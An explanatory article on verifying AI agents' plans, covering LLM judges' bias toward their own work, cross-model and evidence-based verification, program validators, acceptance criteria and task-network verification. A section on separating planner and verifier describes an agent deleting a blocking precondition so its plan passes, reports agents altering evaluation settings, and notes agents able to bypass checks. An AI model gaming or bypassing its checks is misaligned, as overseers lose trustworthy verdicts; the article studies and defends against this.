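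Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, over one point, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the judges' preference for their own selections on the average score fell to 0.003 points.

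They then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The label alone moved the average score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Six of them scored selections higher with the "own" label than with no label, and lower with the "other" label than with no label.

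A shift of 0.43 on a one-to-seven scale is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5%. The two studies therefore differ less on the size of the effect than on its importance, which depends on how close a plan is to the acceptance threshold.

Chae and colleagues also tried the labels on 90 research proposals, the closest thing to plans in their study. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. Feasibility is the closest criterion to what a plan verifier judges, so one can't assume that a judge will score a plan higher when it is labelled as the judge's own.

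The simplest remedy is not to tell the judge who wrote the plan. Attributing every plan to "another model" in the hope of making the judge stricter would probably lower the scores of sound and flawed plans alike, and it gives the judge no new way to tell them apart.

### When the judge doesn't know whose error it is

Using a fresh context and no author label removes most of the known causes of leniency. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for the leniency that remains. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. The researchers kept only the wrong answers and had all six models judge each one in a fresh context, without saying which model had written it. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance among the 122,364 judgments was a false accept.

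All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of the others. The researchers estimated this effect after adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing its errors are. They report it as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a model accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts another model's. The six ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70 to 90% of its own.

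A general preference for familiar wording could produce the same pattern. To test this, the researchers gave the judges equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The models also favoured their own correct answers, but their preference for their own wrong answers was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). For most individual models, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether there was a difference. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the effect, and something linked to the errors themselves appears to explain the rest.

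Another experiment suggests shared ignorance. The researchers hid the wrong answer and had the same model solve the question again. In 79% of cases, the model made the same error or one compatible with it. By a separate count, only 125 of 1,503 new answers (8%) were correct. The model had no proposed answer to defend and no author to favour, so neither bias explains the repeated errors.

Jin and colleagues suggest shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes, but don't claim to have identified the cause. Style should matter less in a plan made of fixed actions, because "Stop, copy, restart, compare, switch" reveals very little about which model wrote it. If the planner's own model accepts that plan in a fresh context, the more likely explanation is that it has learned the same mistake about when a shop can reopen.

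### Another model, another family

A verifier can also differ from the planner in what it has learned. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions, from Sudoku and school mathematics to specialist science. The main comparison used 21 models trained in the usual way to follow instructions. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family (larger or smaller versions of the same product line), and those of models from other families.

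Each pair's score was the share of right answers among those the judge accepted, minus the share among all the answers. On average, the score was lowest when models judged their own answers, slightly higher for answers from their own model family, and highest for answers from other families. Models that solved more questions were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

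The strongest models in Lu and colleagues' test gained little from judging themselves, which is a problem for anyone who wants the best available model to both write the plan and check it. Lu and colleagues suggest one reason is that these models already question their own work while answering, so a further check by the same model mostly repeats the first. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of outputs, compared with 1 to 2% for two older families.

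Model family is only a rough guide to how different two models are. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from the same company, as separate families. They also measured similarity directly by turning each model's answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists. The more alike two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's errors, even when the models came from different families. Working out how much two verifiers' errors overlap, and how this affects their combined error rate, requires a separate calculation.

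A verifier must be capable as well as different from the planner. Larger models judged answers more accurately overall and rejected fewer correct ones. A small model from an unrelated family might never have learned the planner's mistaken rule about reopening the shop, but it might also object to sound plans for no good reason.

As with self-checking, the benefit depends on the kind of task. Judges helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, and less on questions that tested knowledge. No question in the study asked for a plan, but a plan for moving a database involves both logic and knowledge. A verifier needs logic to check that each step follows from the table, and knowledge to check that the table has the right preconditions. Models from every family may have learned those preconditions from the same misleading guide.

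### Other evidence

A verifier can make up for knowledge that both it and the planner lack by checking the actual environment. Suppose the judge of the database plan is allowed to read the shop's settings and finds that the shop writes to the old database until the switch. The early restart conflicts with that fact, whatever the judge has learned from guides, and even if the judge is the same model that wrote the plan.

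*Verify2Act* (2026) tests a version of this idea on plans for a robot that handles objects. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes the plans. Before the robot moves, a simulator predicts the situation each plan would lead to, and a critic judges the prediction. The model alone proposed a correct plan in 93% of episodes. With the simulator and critic, every plan the robot carried out was correct, while the competing methods acted on an incorrect plan in 5 to 7% of episodes.

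The benefit depended on the quality of the evidence. With a different simulator, the critic could not confirm 38% of the plans within the allowed number of new attempts, and the robot carried these out anyway. They succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for confirmed plans. Some failures came from the robot's movements rather than the plan, but the critic's confirmation predicted success so poorly that it was hardly worth waiting for.

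A model can misread good evidence. In the planning method from *As Expected?* (2026), a model writes down what should happen after an action and then compares this with what did happen. This checks a plan's execution, not the plan in advance. The researchers labelled 300 of these comparisons by hand and found that the model was right in 87% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones, where it had to work out how objects had changed or moved.

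The evidence must also bear on the exact point in doubt. Jin and colleagues showed five of their models an image with a marked region and a claim about where the region lay, for example in the left half. Without help, the models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. Telling them the region's true vertical position, which is irrelevant to a question about left and right, did not help (44%). Telling them the true horizontal position, which settles the question, raised the figure to only 57%.

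Jin and colleagues built a checking method on this principle. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question that would separate them. It answers that question in a fresh context from the image alone, then decides in another fresh context which of the two answers the observation supports. Across the five datasets, the average false accept rate fell from 73% to 40%. The false reject rate, inferred from the averages, rose from about 16% to 38%, so the judges became stricter but also somewhat better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

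### The case for keeping the same model

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *VERIHARNESS* that the judge may not have to be a different model from the planner if evidence can correct a model's mistaken ideas, and they support this with a large experiment. They point out that when the planner is already the strongest model available, no stronger judge exists, so their system, VeriHarness, uses one model for both jobs and changes everything else.

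The model attempts a task ten times. Two checkers, both the same model in separate contexts, then examine the results with tools for reading files, searching and running code. One looks for evidence to settle the points on which the attempts differ, and the other tries to disprove the points on which all ten agree. A third context reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

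The researchers give the example of a report on a company's revenue. Two attempts give 100 million, taken from a draft, and one gives 120 million, from the final accounts. All three label the figure as dollars. The first checker finds that the final accounts replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. The second checks the currency in the source, although nobody had disputed it, and finds that it should be euros.

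Zhang, Han and colleagues expect the same model to catch errors here mainly because of how the checking is set up, rather than how good a judge the model is. Several attempts can reveal competing answers that a model working on a single attempt may never consider. A checker with a finished product can spend all its effort on one claim. It can look up or recalculate something that the original attempt skipped, even with the same tools. It can also follow a written collection of checks, which the researchers call skills, based on how such work has gone wrong before.

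They tested the system on five sets of long tasks, including financial analysis, spreadsheets and programming. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with tools chooses an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness chooses an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness chooses and corrects | 53.4 | 56.1 |
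| As above, both checkers in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| As above, separate contexts but no written checks | 51.3 | 53.8 |

The full system gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. Giving the model tools and a single instruction to choose the best attempt achieved about half of what VeriHarness achieved by choosing. Keeping the two checkers in separate contexts was worth 0.8 points, and the written checks were worth more than two. In this experiment, then, knowing what to look for mattered more than dividing up the conversation. (Even the version with one context for both checkers kept it apart from the original attempts, so the 0.8 points don't measure the value of a fresh context as such.)

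The results also show that a shared model remains a weakness when its attempts agree on a wrong answer. On one set of tasks, the ten attempts by Claude agreed completely on 917 points, and 34% of these were wrong. Choosing among the attempts with VeriHarness gained 6.1 points when their answers to a task differed, but only 0.6 when all ten gave the same answer. The second checker never overturned a unanimous answer that was right, but it also failed to overturn many that were wrong. In about 70% of those failures, it had tested a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step.

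When the researchers let the system write new checks from its past failures, two separate runs produced the same warning that a recalculation matching the existing answers does not confirm them. A model that reuses its method will repeat any error the method contains.

VeriHarness checked finished products, not plans. It shows that the planner's own model can be a useful verifier when it has new evidence and good instructions. Because the researchers deliberately left out a comparison with a judge from another model family, it doesn't show that the planner's model is as good as a different model with the same help.

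An operator could apply the method to the database move by asking the planner's model for ten plans. If seven restart writes at the end and three restart them early, the disagreement shows the operator what to look up in the shop's settings. If all ten restart writes early, there is no disagreement to show this. The checker would then need a written instruction such as "for every pair of steps, establish which database receives an order placed between them".

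### A program

A program checker gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same plan and specification, and neither leniency nor a persuasive explanation can affect that verdict.

A verifier can miss the planner's errors if the planner's model also wrote the specification used to check the plan. For example, a model that plans a restart too early may, for the same reason, omit from the table of actions the precondition that would have ruled this out. The verifier is fully separate from the planner only if someone or something else supplies the rules or tests them against the real system.

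In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent plays unfamiliar computer games with the help of a program that models how each game behaves. One program checks that this model reproduces what the agent observed in earlier attempts, and another checks that the planner's plans reach the goal within the model. During play, a third program compares the predicted screen with the real one after every step and stops the plan as soon as they differ.

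### Keeping the planner's hands off the check

None of these separations helps if the planner can change the verifier. In the database example, the planner could delete the precondition "The shop is switched" from the table's row for restarting writes, and a sound program checker would then accept the flawed plan. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent told to produce a plan that passes may treat a precondition that blocks its plan as a fault to repair.

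OpenAI has said that in July 2026 some of its agents altered evaluation settings.

The planner therefore needs read access to the specification but not write access. The same goes for the verifier's program or prompt, the written checks, the stored verdicts and any evidence that the verifier consults. If the planner can edit the shop's settings file, the file is no longer independent evidence about the shop. The verifier should not alter the evidence either. VeriHarness gives its checkers read-only access to the original files and the ten attempts, cuts off their network access and lets them write only to an output folder.

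The planner must also be unable to bypass the check. In the game-playing system, the agent is supposed to send its plans through the program that stops at the first mismatch, but it can also act on the game directly. The developers instruct it to use the program as early as possible, which works only if the agent the check is meant to control follows the instruction. For the database move, it is safer to withhold the live system's password from the planner and have the executor refuse any plan that differs from the version the verifier accepted.

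## Writing acceptance criteria for plans and task decompositions

A verifier can test only the requirements that someone has written down, however well the operator separates it from the planner. Suppose the planner adds a sixth step to the correct database plan, making it stop, copy, compare, switch, restart, delete the old database. The table of actions gains a row for deletion, with the precondition "The shop is switched" and the effect "The old database is gone". Every action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it, and the plan ends with the shop switched and writes on, so a program checker would accept it.

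But the company had to keep its old records for thirty days. The accountants knew this, the manager who ordered the move assumed that everyone did, and nobody put it in the specification. A stricter program would not catch the omission. A model judge might flag a possible rule about old records, since many companies have one, but the thirty-day period isn't in the plan or the table.

Where the company adds the rule also matters. If it adds "the old database exists" to the goal, the verifier will reject every plan that deletes the database, even one that waits a year. If it instead makes "thirty days have passed since the switch" a precondition of deletion, the verifier will allow deletion exactly when the company does. No action in the table makes thirty days pass, so the planner has to end this plan at the restart and leave deletion to a later plan.

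### From an expectation to a test

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, studied requirements that users expect an agent to meet but don't state. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space and assumes it will keep active projects and files without a backup.

The researchers write each expectation as a criterion and a pass condition. The criterion is a sentence, such as "Agent verified backup status before deletion". The pass condition specifies the events that satisfy it, in this case that the agent calls the backup service's status check before it calls any delete action. A program can look for those calls and compare their order. With a criterion like "The agent took care not to lose files", the result would depend on the reader's judgment.

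Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 such scenarios in a simulated environment. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of them. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this result doesn't measure how often models fail on everyday requests. An agent could also discover each hidden requirement by looking around, whereas in real use the thirty-day rule might be in a contract that the agent can't open.

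The best person to supply such requirements is therefore someone who would be held responsible for the missing records. A model can still help by drafting questions for each irreversible step about who uses what the step will remove and how long they will need it.

Acceptance criteria can also come from company policy. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a system in which an agent writes checkers for other agents' work. They point out that an agent handling a refund must also get the customer's confirmation first and report back afterwards, which company policy requires but the request doesn't mention. Their system gives the agent writing the checker a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines, and tells it to look up the ones that apply.

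Veritas also tells the author to declare a requirement unchecked if the available evidence can't show whether it is met, rather than invent a substitute. For the database move, nobody can confirm that the copy contains every order until the copying is done. A verifier that reads only the plan should list this requirement as unchecked, so the company knows to test it later.

Experts also make mistakes with acceptance criteria. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults with tests for the repairs. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for having tests that might reject a valid repair. Of the 500 tasks in a cleaned-up version, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

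### Criteria for a task decomposition

A plan that divides work among several agents can fail even if every agent does its job. Suppose a planner has three agents move a shop's orders to a new database. The first copies 50,000 orders. The second compares each order in the copy with the original and finds no differences. The third switches the shop to the new database. All three correctly report success. But nobody told any of them to stop writes to the old database, so 80 orders placed between the copy and the switch exist only there.

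The table lists what a decomposition must satisfy and how to test each point.

| Criterion | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The subtasks together suffice for the goal | Assume that each subtask delivers its stated result and nothing more, then see whether the goal follows | Writes are off, and no subtask restarts them |
| The dependencies are complete | For everything a subtask needs, find the starting fact or earlier subtask that supplies it | Copying needs writes off, and no subtask stops them |
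| The dependencies contain no cycle | Keep crossing out subtasks that depend on nothing still on the list; if some can never go, there is a cycle | The comparison waits for the switch, and the switch waits for the comparison |
| Each output is what the next subtask needs | Compare the output's name, format and meaning with the input that the next subtask expects | The copying agent delivers a compressed file, but the comparing agent needs a database it can search |
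| No subtasks conflict | For each pair that may run at the same time, see whether one undoes something the other needs | One agent removes duplicate orders while another is comparing them |
| Each subtask has a test of completion | Write down an observation that would be false if the subtask had failed | "The comparison went well" |

The three-agent plan fails the dependency test because copying requires writes to be off, and no step turns them off. If the goal were only that the shop is switched to the new database and writes are on, the plan would pass the sufficiency test, since the shop is switched and writes never stopped. It would fail that test too if the goal were more complete, for example if it also required the new database to contain every order.

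The test of sufficiency works best when the larger task has its own definition. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues) discusses planning languages in which a task that still has to be divided up can have preconditions and effects, as an action does. For example, "transfer the records" might have the precondition that writes are off and the effect that a copy exists and has been compared with the original. A checker can then test whether copying and then comparing would produce that effect.

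*ASTRA* (2026), a system from Beike Language and Intelligence for producing training tasks, scores decomposed questions on similar criteria. A language model judges whether the listed dependencies are necessary, whether each subquestion is indivisible, whether the order makes sense and whether the subquestions are enough to answer the main question. The overall score is the average of the four scores.

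This score would be too lenient as an acceptance rule for plans. In the plan with three agents, the listed dependencies are all necessary, each subtask is a single action and the order is sensible, so the plan scores 0.75 even if the judge marks the subtasks as insufficient. ASTRA's dependency score also covers only the listed dependencies, so a missing one doesn't lower it. A plan that an agent will carry out should be rejected if it fails any one criterion.

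### Hierarchical task networks

The field of automated planning has a formal theory of decomposition called *hierarchical task networks*, or HTNs. In *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) define a primitive task as an action with preconditions and effects, a compound task as one that the planner still has to divide up, and a method as one permitted way of replacing a compound task with smaller tasks.

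A task network is a triple (*T*, ≺, *α*). *T* is a set of tasks, ≺ states which must come before which (and may leave some pairs free), and *α* gives each task a name, so that the same action can occur twice. When a method replaces a task *t*, the new tasks take over *t*'s place in the order, so anything that had to come before *t* must come before all of them. A network of primitive tasks is a solution if it meets two conditions:

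1. the permitted methods can produce it from the initial task;
2. at least one order that ≺ allows is executable from the starting situation.

The first condition lets a company specify how work should be done as well as what the result should be. Suppose its only method for "retire a database" is "make it read-only, wait thirty days, delete it". A plan that deletes the old database straight after the switch may be executable, but the verifier rejects it because no method produces it.

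In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) gave language-model agents networks of this kind, with a completion test for each method. An agent booking a trip could move on from "choose a departing flight" only when its notes contained the number and cost of a flight that fitted the route, the date and the traveller's preferences. With human-written networks, models with 20 or 70 billion parameters could outperform a 120-billion-parameter model without one. Model-written networks also helped overall, but less and not as consistently. People who know a procedure can therefore help an agent by writing such a network, as well as by listing what it must not do.

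### Why a decomposition is harder to check than a sequence

A program can check a plain sequence of actions quickly, but checking whether the sequence fits a task network can take far more work. Behnke and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. No known algorithm solves it in polynomial time for every network.

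Checking is difficult because the actions carry no labels showing which compound task they came from, so the checker has to work this out. In the proof, Behnke and colleagues turn a puzzle called vertex cover into a plan check. The puzzle is to decide, given some points joined by lines, whether you can choose *k* points so that every line has at least one of them as an end. Each line becomes a compound task that a method can replace with an action named after either end. For each point that you don't choose, another compound task uses up all the actions with one name.

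For a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c*, and with *k* set to 1, the sequence to check contains three *a*'s, three *b*'s and three *c*'s. Two corners stay unchosen, so two compound tasks use up all the actions of two names, say *a* and *c*. That leaves three *b*'s for the three sides, but the side between *a* and *c* can't become a *b*. The other choices fail in the same way, so the sequence doesn't fit the network. To find this, the checker had to establish that no single corner touches all three sides. A triangle offers only three choices, but the number grows very quickly as points are added.

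The actions in this proof have no preconditions or effects, and the methods impose no order. The problem is therefore hard even when the agent can obviously carry out the sequence.

The check becomes polynomial if every method puts its steps in one fixed order, because it is then equivalent to testing whether a sentence fits a context-free grammar, the kind that describes most programming languages. The planner can also make the check easier by stating which step belongs to which task, so that a program only has to compare the order of each pair of steps. Listing the methods it used is not enough, because matching the resulting tasks to the steps is NP-complete by itself, as Behnke and colleagues prove.

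Labels also matter for logs from several agents. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) proves that verification remains NP-hard even if the tasks form independent chains, such as a separate to-do list for each agent. If each line of the log is labeled with the agent responsible, a program only has to compare each agent's lines with that agent's list.

Methods with variables, such as "copy database *x* to server *y*", make the problem harder still. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) proves that checking a plan directly against such methods is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. If a method may also replace a task with nothing, the problem is EXPTIME-complete and provably has no polynomial-time solution. Fixing the order of the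 steps no longer helps. Filling in every name beforehand removes the variables, but in a large task it can produce too many combinations to handle.

### When the planner writes the tests

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system whose planner divides a task into subtasks and gives each one an instruction, named inputs and outputs, and a set of completion tests. The planner writes the tests because writing them for every subtask takes time and the planner already has the information about what each subtask is for. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a model judge.

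A smaller model carries out each subtask without seeing the overall task. If its output fails any test, it gets the error message and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan using the record of what went wrong.

In one example, from a mathematics olympiad, the task was to find a value of *x* for which an equation has no solution, whatever the value of another quantity, *a*. The executor answered −2 and 2, because both made a denominator zero. A general-purpose judge that saw only this step accepted the answer. The planner's test, which substituted both values into the original equation, showed that −2 always satisfies it, so the executor corrected its answer to 2.

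The researchers compared VeriMAP with the planner's model using tools on its own, and with a similar system whose judge saw each subtask's instruction but had no specific tests. The smaller model was GPT-4o-mini throughout.

| Tasks | Planner | Planner's model alone | Plan with a general judge | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over several documents | GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
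| | o3 | 31.8% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | GPT-4.1 | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| | o3 | 39.2% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Olympiads (mathematics) | GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |
| | o3 | 58.6% | 56.9% | 68.4% |

VeriMAP's largest gain over the next-best method was 9.8 percentage points, on Olympiads with o3 as the planner. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, the gain on the same problems was only 0.4 points. On document questions with o3, VeriMAP did ten points worse than the general judge. These models are now old, but VeriMAP depends on the planner by design. Xu and colleagues warn that a weaker planner may write worse tests as well as worse plans.

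With tests written by GPT-4.1, VeriMAP got 58.8% of the Olympiads problems wrong. In 55.4% of all the problems, those tests had passed a wrong result, so the false accept rate was about 94%. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the same calculation gives a false accept rate of about 39%, compared with 100% for the general judge. But the planner's tests also rejected about 53% of the correct programs, while the general judge rejected none.

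A planner that has misunderstood a task will write the misunderstanding into its tests, just as it would into a specification. If it thinks the early restart is correct, it might test only whether the copy contains as many orders as the old database did when copying ended, and the copy would pass. The planner's tests can catch an executor that departs from the plan, but to catch an error in the plan itself, someone else has to write at least some of the tests, working from the request and the company's rules.

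### How well agents write checkers

Another agent could write the tests, if agents are good at it. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write checking programs for 222 tasks that involved calling software functions, changing records or repairing code. Each program had to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

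The score for each of the 19 models is the percentage of valid solutions its checkers accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones they rejected, minus 100. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.1, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 54.0. Opus scored 66.2 in a different agent framework, Claude Code.

Every model was better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2 to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2% of valid ones. Astra's false accept rate was about 5%, and its false reject rate was about 33%. Checkers for function calls accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average, but checkers for changes to records accepted only 27.7%.

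In the detailed records, which cover nine models, 88 to 96% of false rejects came from checkers that rejected every solution they were given. An operator could detect such a checker by running it on a single correct solution.

In one banking task, the checker's author made a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless one that looks up a customer's past disputes. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The author's test solution didn't use that operation, and the test never finished because the agent had used up its allowance for running code. In other cases the author's tests passed, but they covered only solutions that followed the author's assumptions.

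Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in a checker back to the task, then testing the checker on a solution that differs in a way the task permits. For the database move, the operator could test a plan with an added step that counts the orders before copying. If the checker rejects this plan, it is requiring one particular plan when the task allows others. The operator should also test a plan that breaks exactly one rule, such as one that deletes the old database on day 29.

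Veritas is designed to prevent such errors while the agent is writing the checker. Besides the library of rules, the agent gets a list of the evidence the checker will have and nine principles for writing the checker. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured how well the resulting checkers agreed with the official verdicts on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model was GLM-5.2 in every case.

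| How the agent wrote the checker | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Veritas | 0.787 |
| Veritas without the list of evidence | 0.726 |
| Veritas without the library of rules | 0.472 |
| Veritas without the writing principles | 0.250 |
| Same agent framework with none of the three | 0.563 |
| Best of seven ordinary agent frameworks | 0.726 |

Without the writing principles, the extra information did more harm than good, because the agent added more checks and rejected more correct work. The library had a large effect partly because 775 of its rules came from τ²-bench's own banking policies and from airline tasks that were not in the test. A company that supplied its own policies would have the same advantage, but a general library might help less.

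Veritas also led the ordinary frameworks by 0.03 to 0.08 on three sets of programming, command-line and scientific tasks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own framework did better on all three. The checkers were still too strict. Those from Veritas with GLM-5.2 accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on the command-line tasks.

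## Checking a plan with a program

The program checks that take the least work read a plan without any information about what its actions do. Simulation takes a little more work because the program also needs a table of the actions' preconditions and effects. Model checking can take far more because it searches every order in which the steps could happen. All three need a plan in fixed notation. If a language model translates the plan or the rules from ordinary language, its mistakes can determine whether the plan passes.

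### Structural checks

A structural check examines only the form of a plan. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent whose plans go through eleven structural checks. Nine apply to every plan, and the table illustrates those nine with the database move.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The program can read the plan | A paragraph of prose instead of a list of steps |
| The plan has an acceptable length | 60 steps where the limit is ten |
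| No two subtasks are the same | "Copy the records" appears twice |
| No step refers to itself | Step 3 compares the result of step 3 with the original |
| No step refers to a later one | Step 2 compares the copy made in step 3 |
| No step refers to a missing one | Step 4 uses the result of step 9 in a five-step plan |
| The plan has a final step | No step delivers the end result |
| Each step states what type of result completes it | "Compare" could end in a number, a list or a yes |
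| Every tool exists | A step calls a "sync" tool that the agent doesn't have |

The other two apply to arithmetic questions. They test whether the plan puts the calculation into a single expression and whether it covers the numbers in the question.

These checks need no call to a model, but they can still give wrong verdicts. The rule against duplicates would reject a plan that sensibly counts the orders before and after copying, if both steps had the same wording. A program that corrects the plan as it reads it causes a different problem. In *LEXICON*, a set of planning tests (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), the program replaces any action it doesn't recognise with the known action whose spelling is closest. This is convenient for scoring, but in real use the verdict would apply to the corrected plan, so the executor would have to receive that version.

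Afoud and Wu tried their checks in a small pilot with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model had to answer five questions that each required four linked look-ups.

| Version of the agent | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0 |
| Plain, with a planner | 10 | 0 |
| Program checks, no planner | 10 | 8 |
| Program checks and a planner | 10 | 1 |
| Program checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 |

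The plain agents never gave an answer. They searched until they reached the limit of 12 steps or, when the researchers removed the limit, until the company hosting the model cut them off. In the versions with checks, nine rejected answers led to a different answer that passed, and eight of those rejections came from program checks.

The pilot's results are weaker evidence about checking plans than they appear. The most successful version had no planner, so its program checks examined answers instead of plans. Its second attempt at each question also repeated the first exactly, so its eight correct runs cover only four questions. Every version with checks also had loop controls, such as refusing a tool call identical to an earlier one. Afoud and Wu concede that this control alone may explain why those agents stopped getting stuck in loops.

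Plans made the agent less accurate. It was correct in 1 of the 12 runs that carried out a plan and in 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. Splitting the task left each step with too few searches, and an early error spread to later steps. The version with judges did fairly well only because its judge rejected all five plans it checked, so the agent answered without a plan.

One plan passed every check although it made no sense. The question was about an explorer of the continent where a certain man was born. Step 2 was to find a navigator, and step 3 was to find who explored the east coast of "the region in the result of subtask 2". The result of step 2 was a person, so there was no region to explore. The plan still passed because every reference pointed to an earlier step and each step's result matched the type specified for that step. Afoud and Wu propose comparing the type one step produces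 with the type the next one needs. If the plan states both, a program can compare them before the agent acts.

A model judge can help find such missing checks. In the pilot, a judge flagged an unfilled placeholder that the agent had returned as its answer. All seven program checks on answers had missed it. Adding a check for placeholders took three lines of code.

The flawed database plan, "stop, copy, restart, compare, switch", passes all nine structural checks.

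### Simulating the plan

To find the early restart, a program has to keep track of the situation. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe the validator that Corrêa and colleagues later used to score language models' plans. The group built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. For a plan whose steps happen one after another, the procedure is short:

1. List the facts of the starting situation.
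2. Take the next action and test its preconditions against the list. If one doesn't hold, reject the plan.
3. Remove the facts that the action deletes, then add the facts that it adds.
4. Return to step 2 until no actions are left.
5. Accept the plan if the goal holds in the final list. Otherwise reject it.

*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) gives the third of these steps as a formula. If *M* is the list before an action, the list afterwards is (*M* − deleted facts) ∪ added facts. Any fact missing from the list counts as false, so "writes are off" needs no entry because it holds whenever "writes are on" is absent.

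Here is the procedure applied to the flawed plan.

| Step | Action | Precondition | Does it hold? | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | Writes are on |
| 1 | Stop writes | Writes are on | Yes | (empty) |
| 2 | Copy the records | Writes are off | Yes | A copy exists |
| 3 | Restart writes | The shop is switched | No | Plan rejected |

The program never reaches the comparison or the switch. Even for a plan it accepts, it makes only one pass through the steps, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length.

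By default VAL reports only that a plan has failed, but it can also identify the failed action and list the facts that would have to change. Here it would advise making "the shop is switched" true before step three. VAL doesn't specify an action that would do this, and Howey and colleagues point out that finding a repair can be as hard as planning. But the repair is often clear when the plan already contains an action with the right effect. In the flawed plan that action is the switch, which comes last. Moving it before the restart gives "stop, copy, switch, restart, compare", which fails at step three again because switching needs a finished comparison. Moving the comparison before the switch then gives the correct plan.

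If a precondition is tested only when the copying of 50,000 orders begins, the test would miss a restart twenty minutes later. VAL therefore accepts *invariants*, conditions that must hold for as long as an action lasts. It splits a long action into a start and an end and tests the invariant after each action that happens between them.

Quantities that change continuously are harder to check. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 stays above zero while *t* goes from 0 to 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at *t* = 1. A program that tested only the two ends would accept the plan, so VAL has to check whether the curve crosses zero anywhere between them. The group needed this for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charge could dip below its minimum between two moments when it was sufficient.

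### What soundness guarantees

If a sound validator accepts a plan, the plan meets the specification, however long or unusual it is. But the plan can still be bad if the specification omits a requirement, such as the thirty-day rule for old records, or is wrong about the real system. For example, a second service might also write to the old database and continue after the web shop's writes are stopped. The list would then show writes as off while new orders kept arriving.

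The validator must also be correct. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that the validator VAL accepted some flawed plans and crashed on some correct ones. A second validator, INVAL, follows the written definitions more closely, but it was much slower and never finished on some correct plans.

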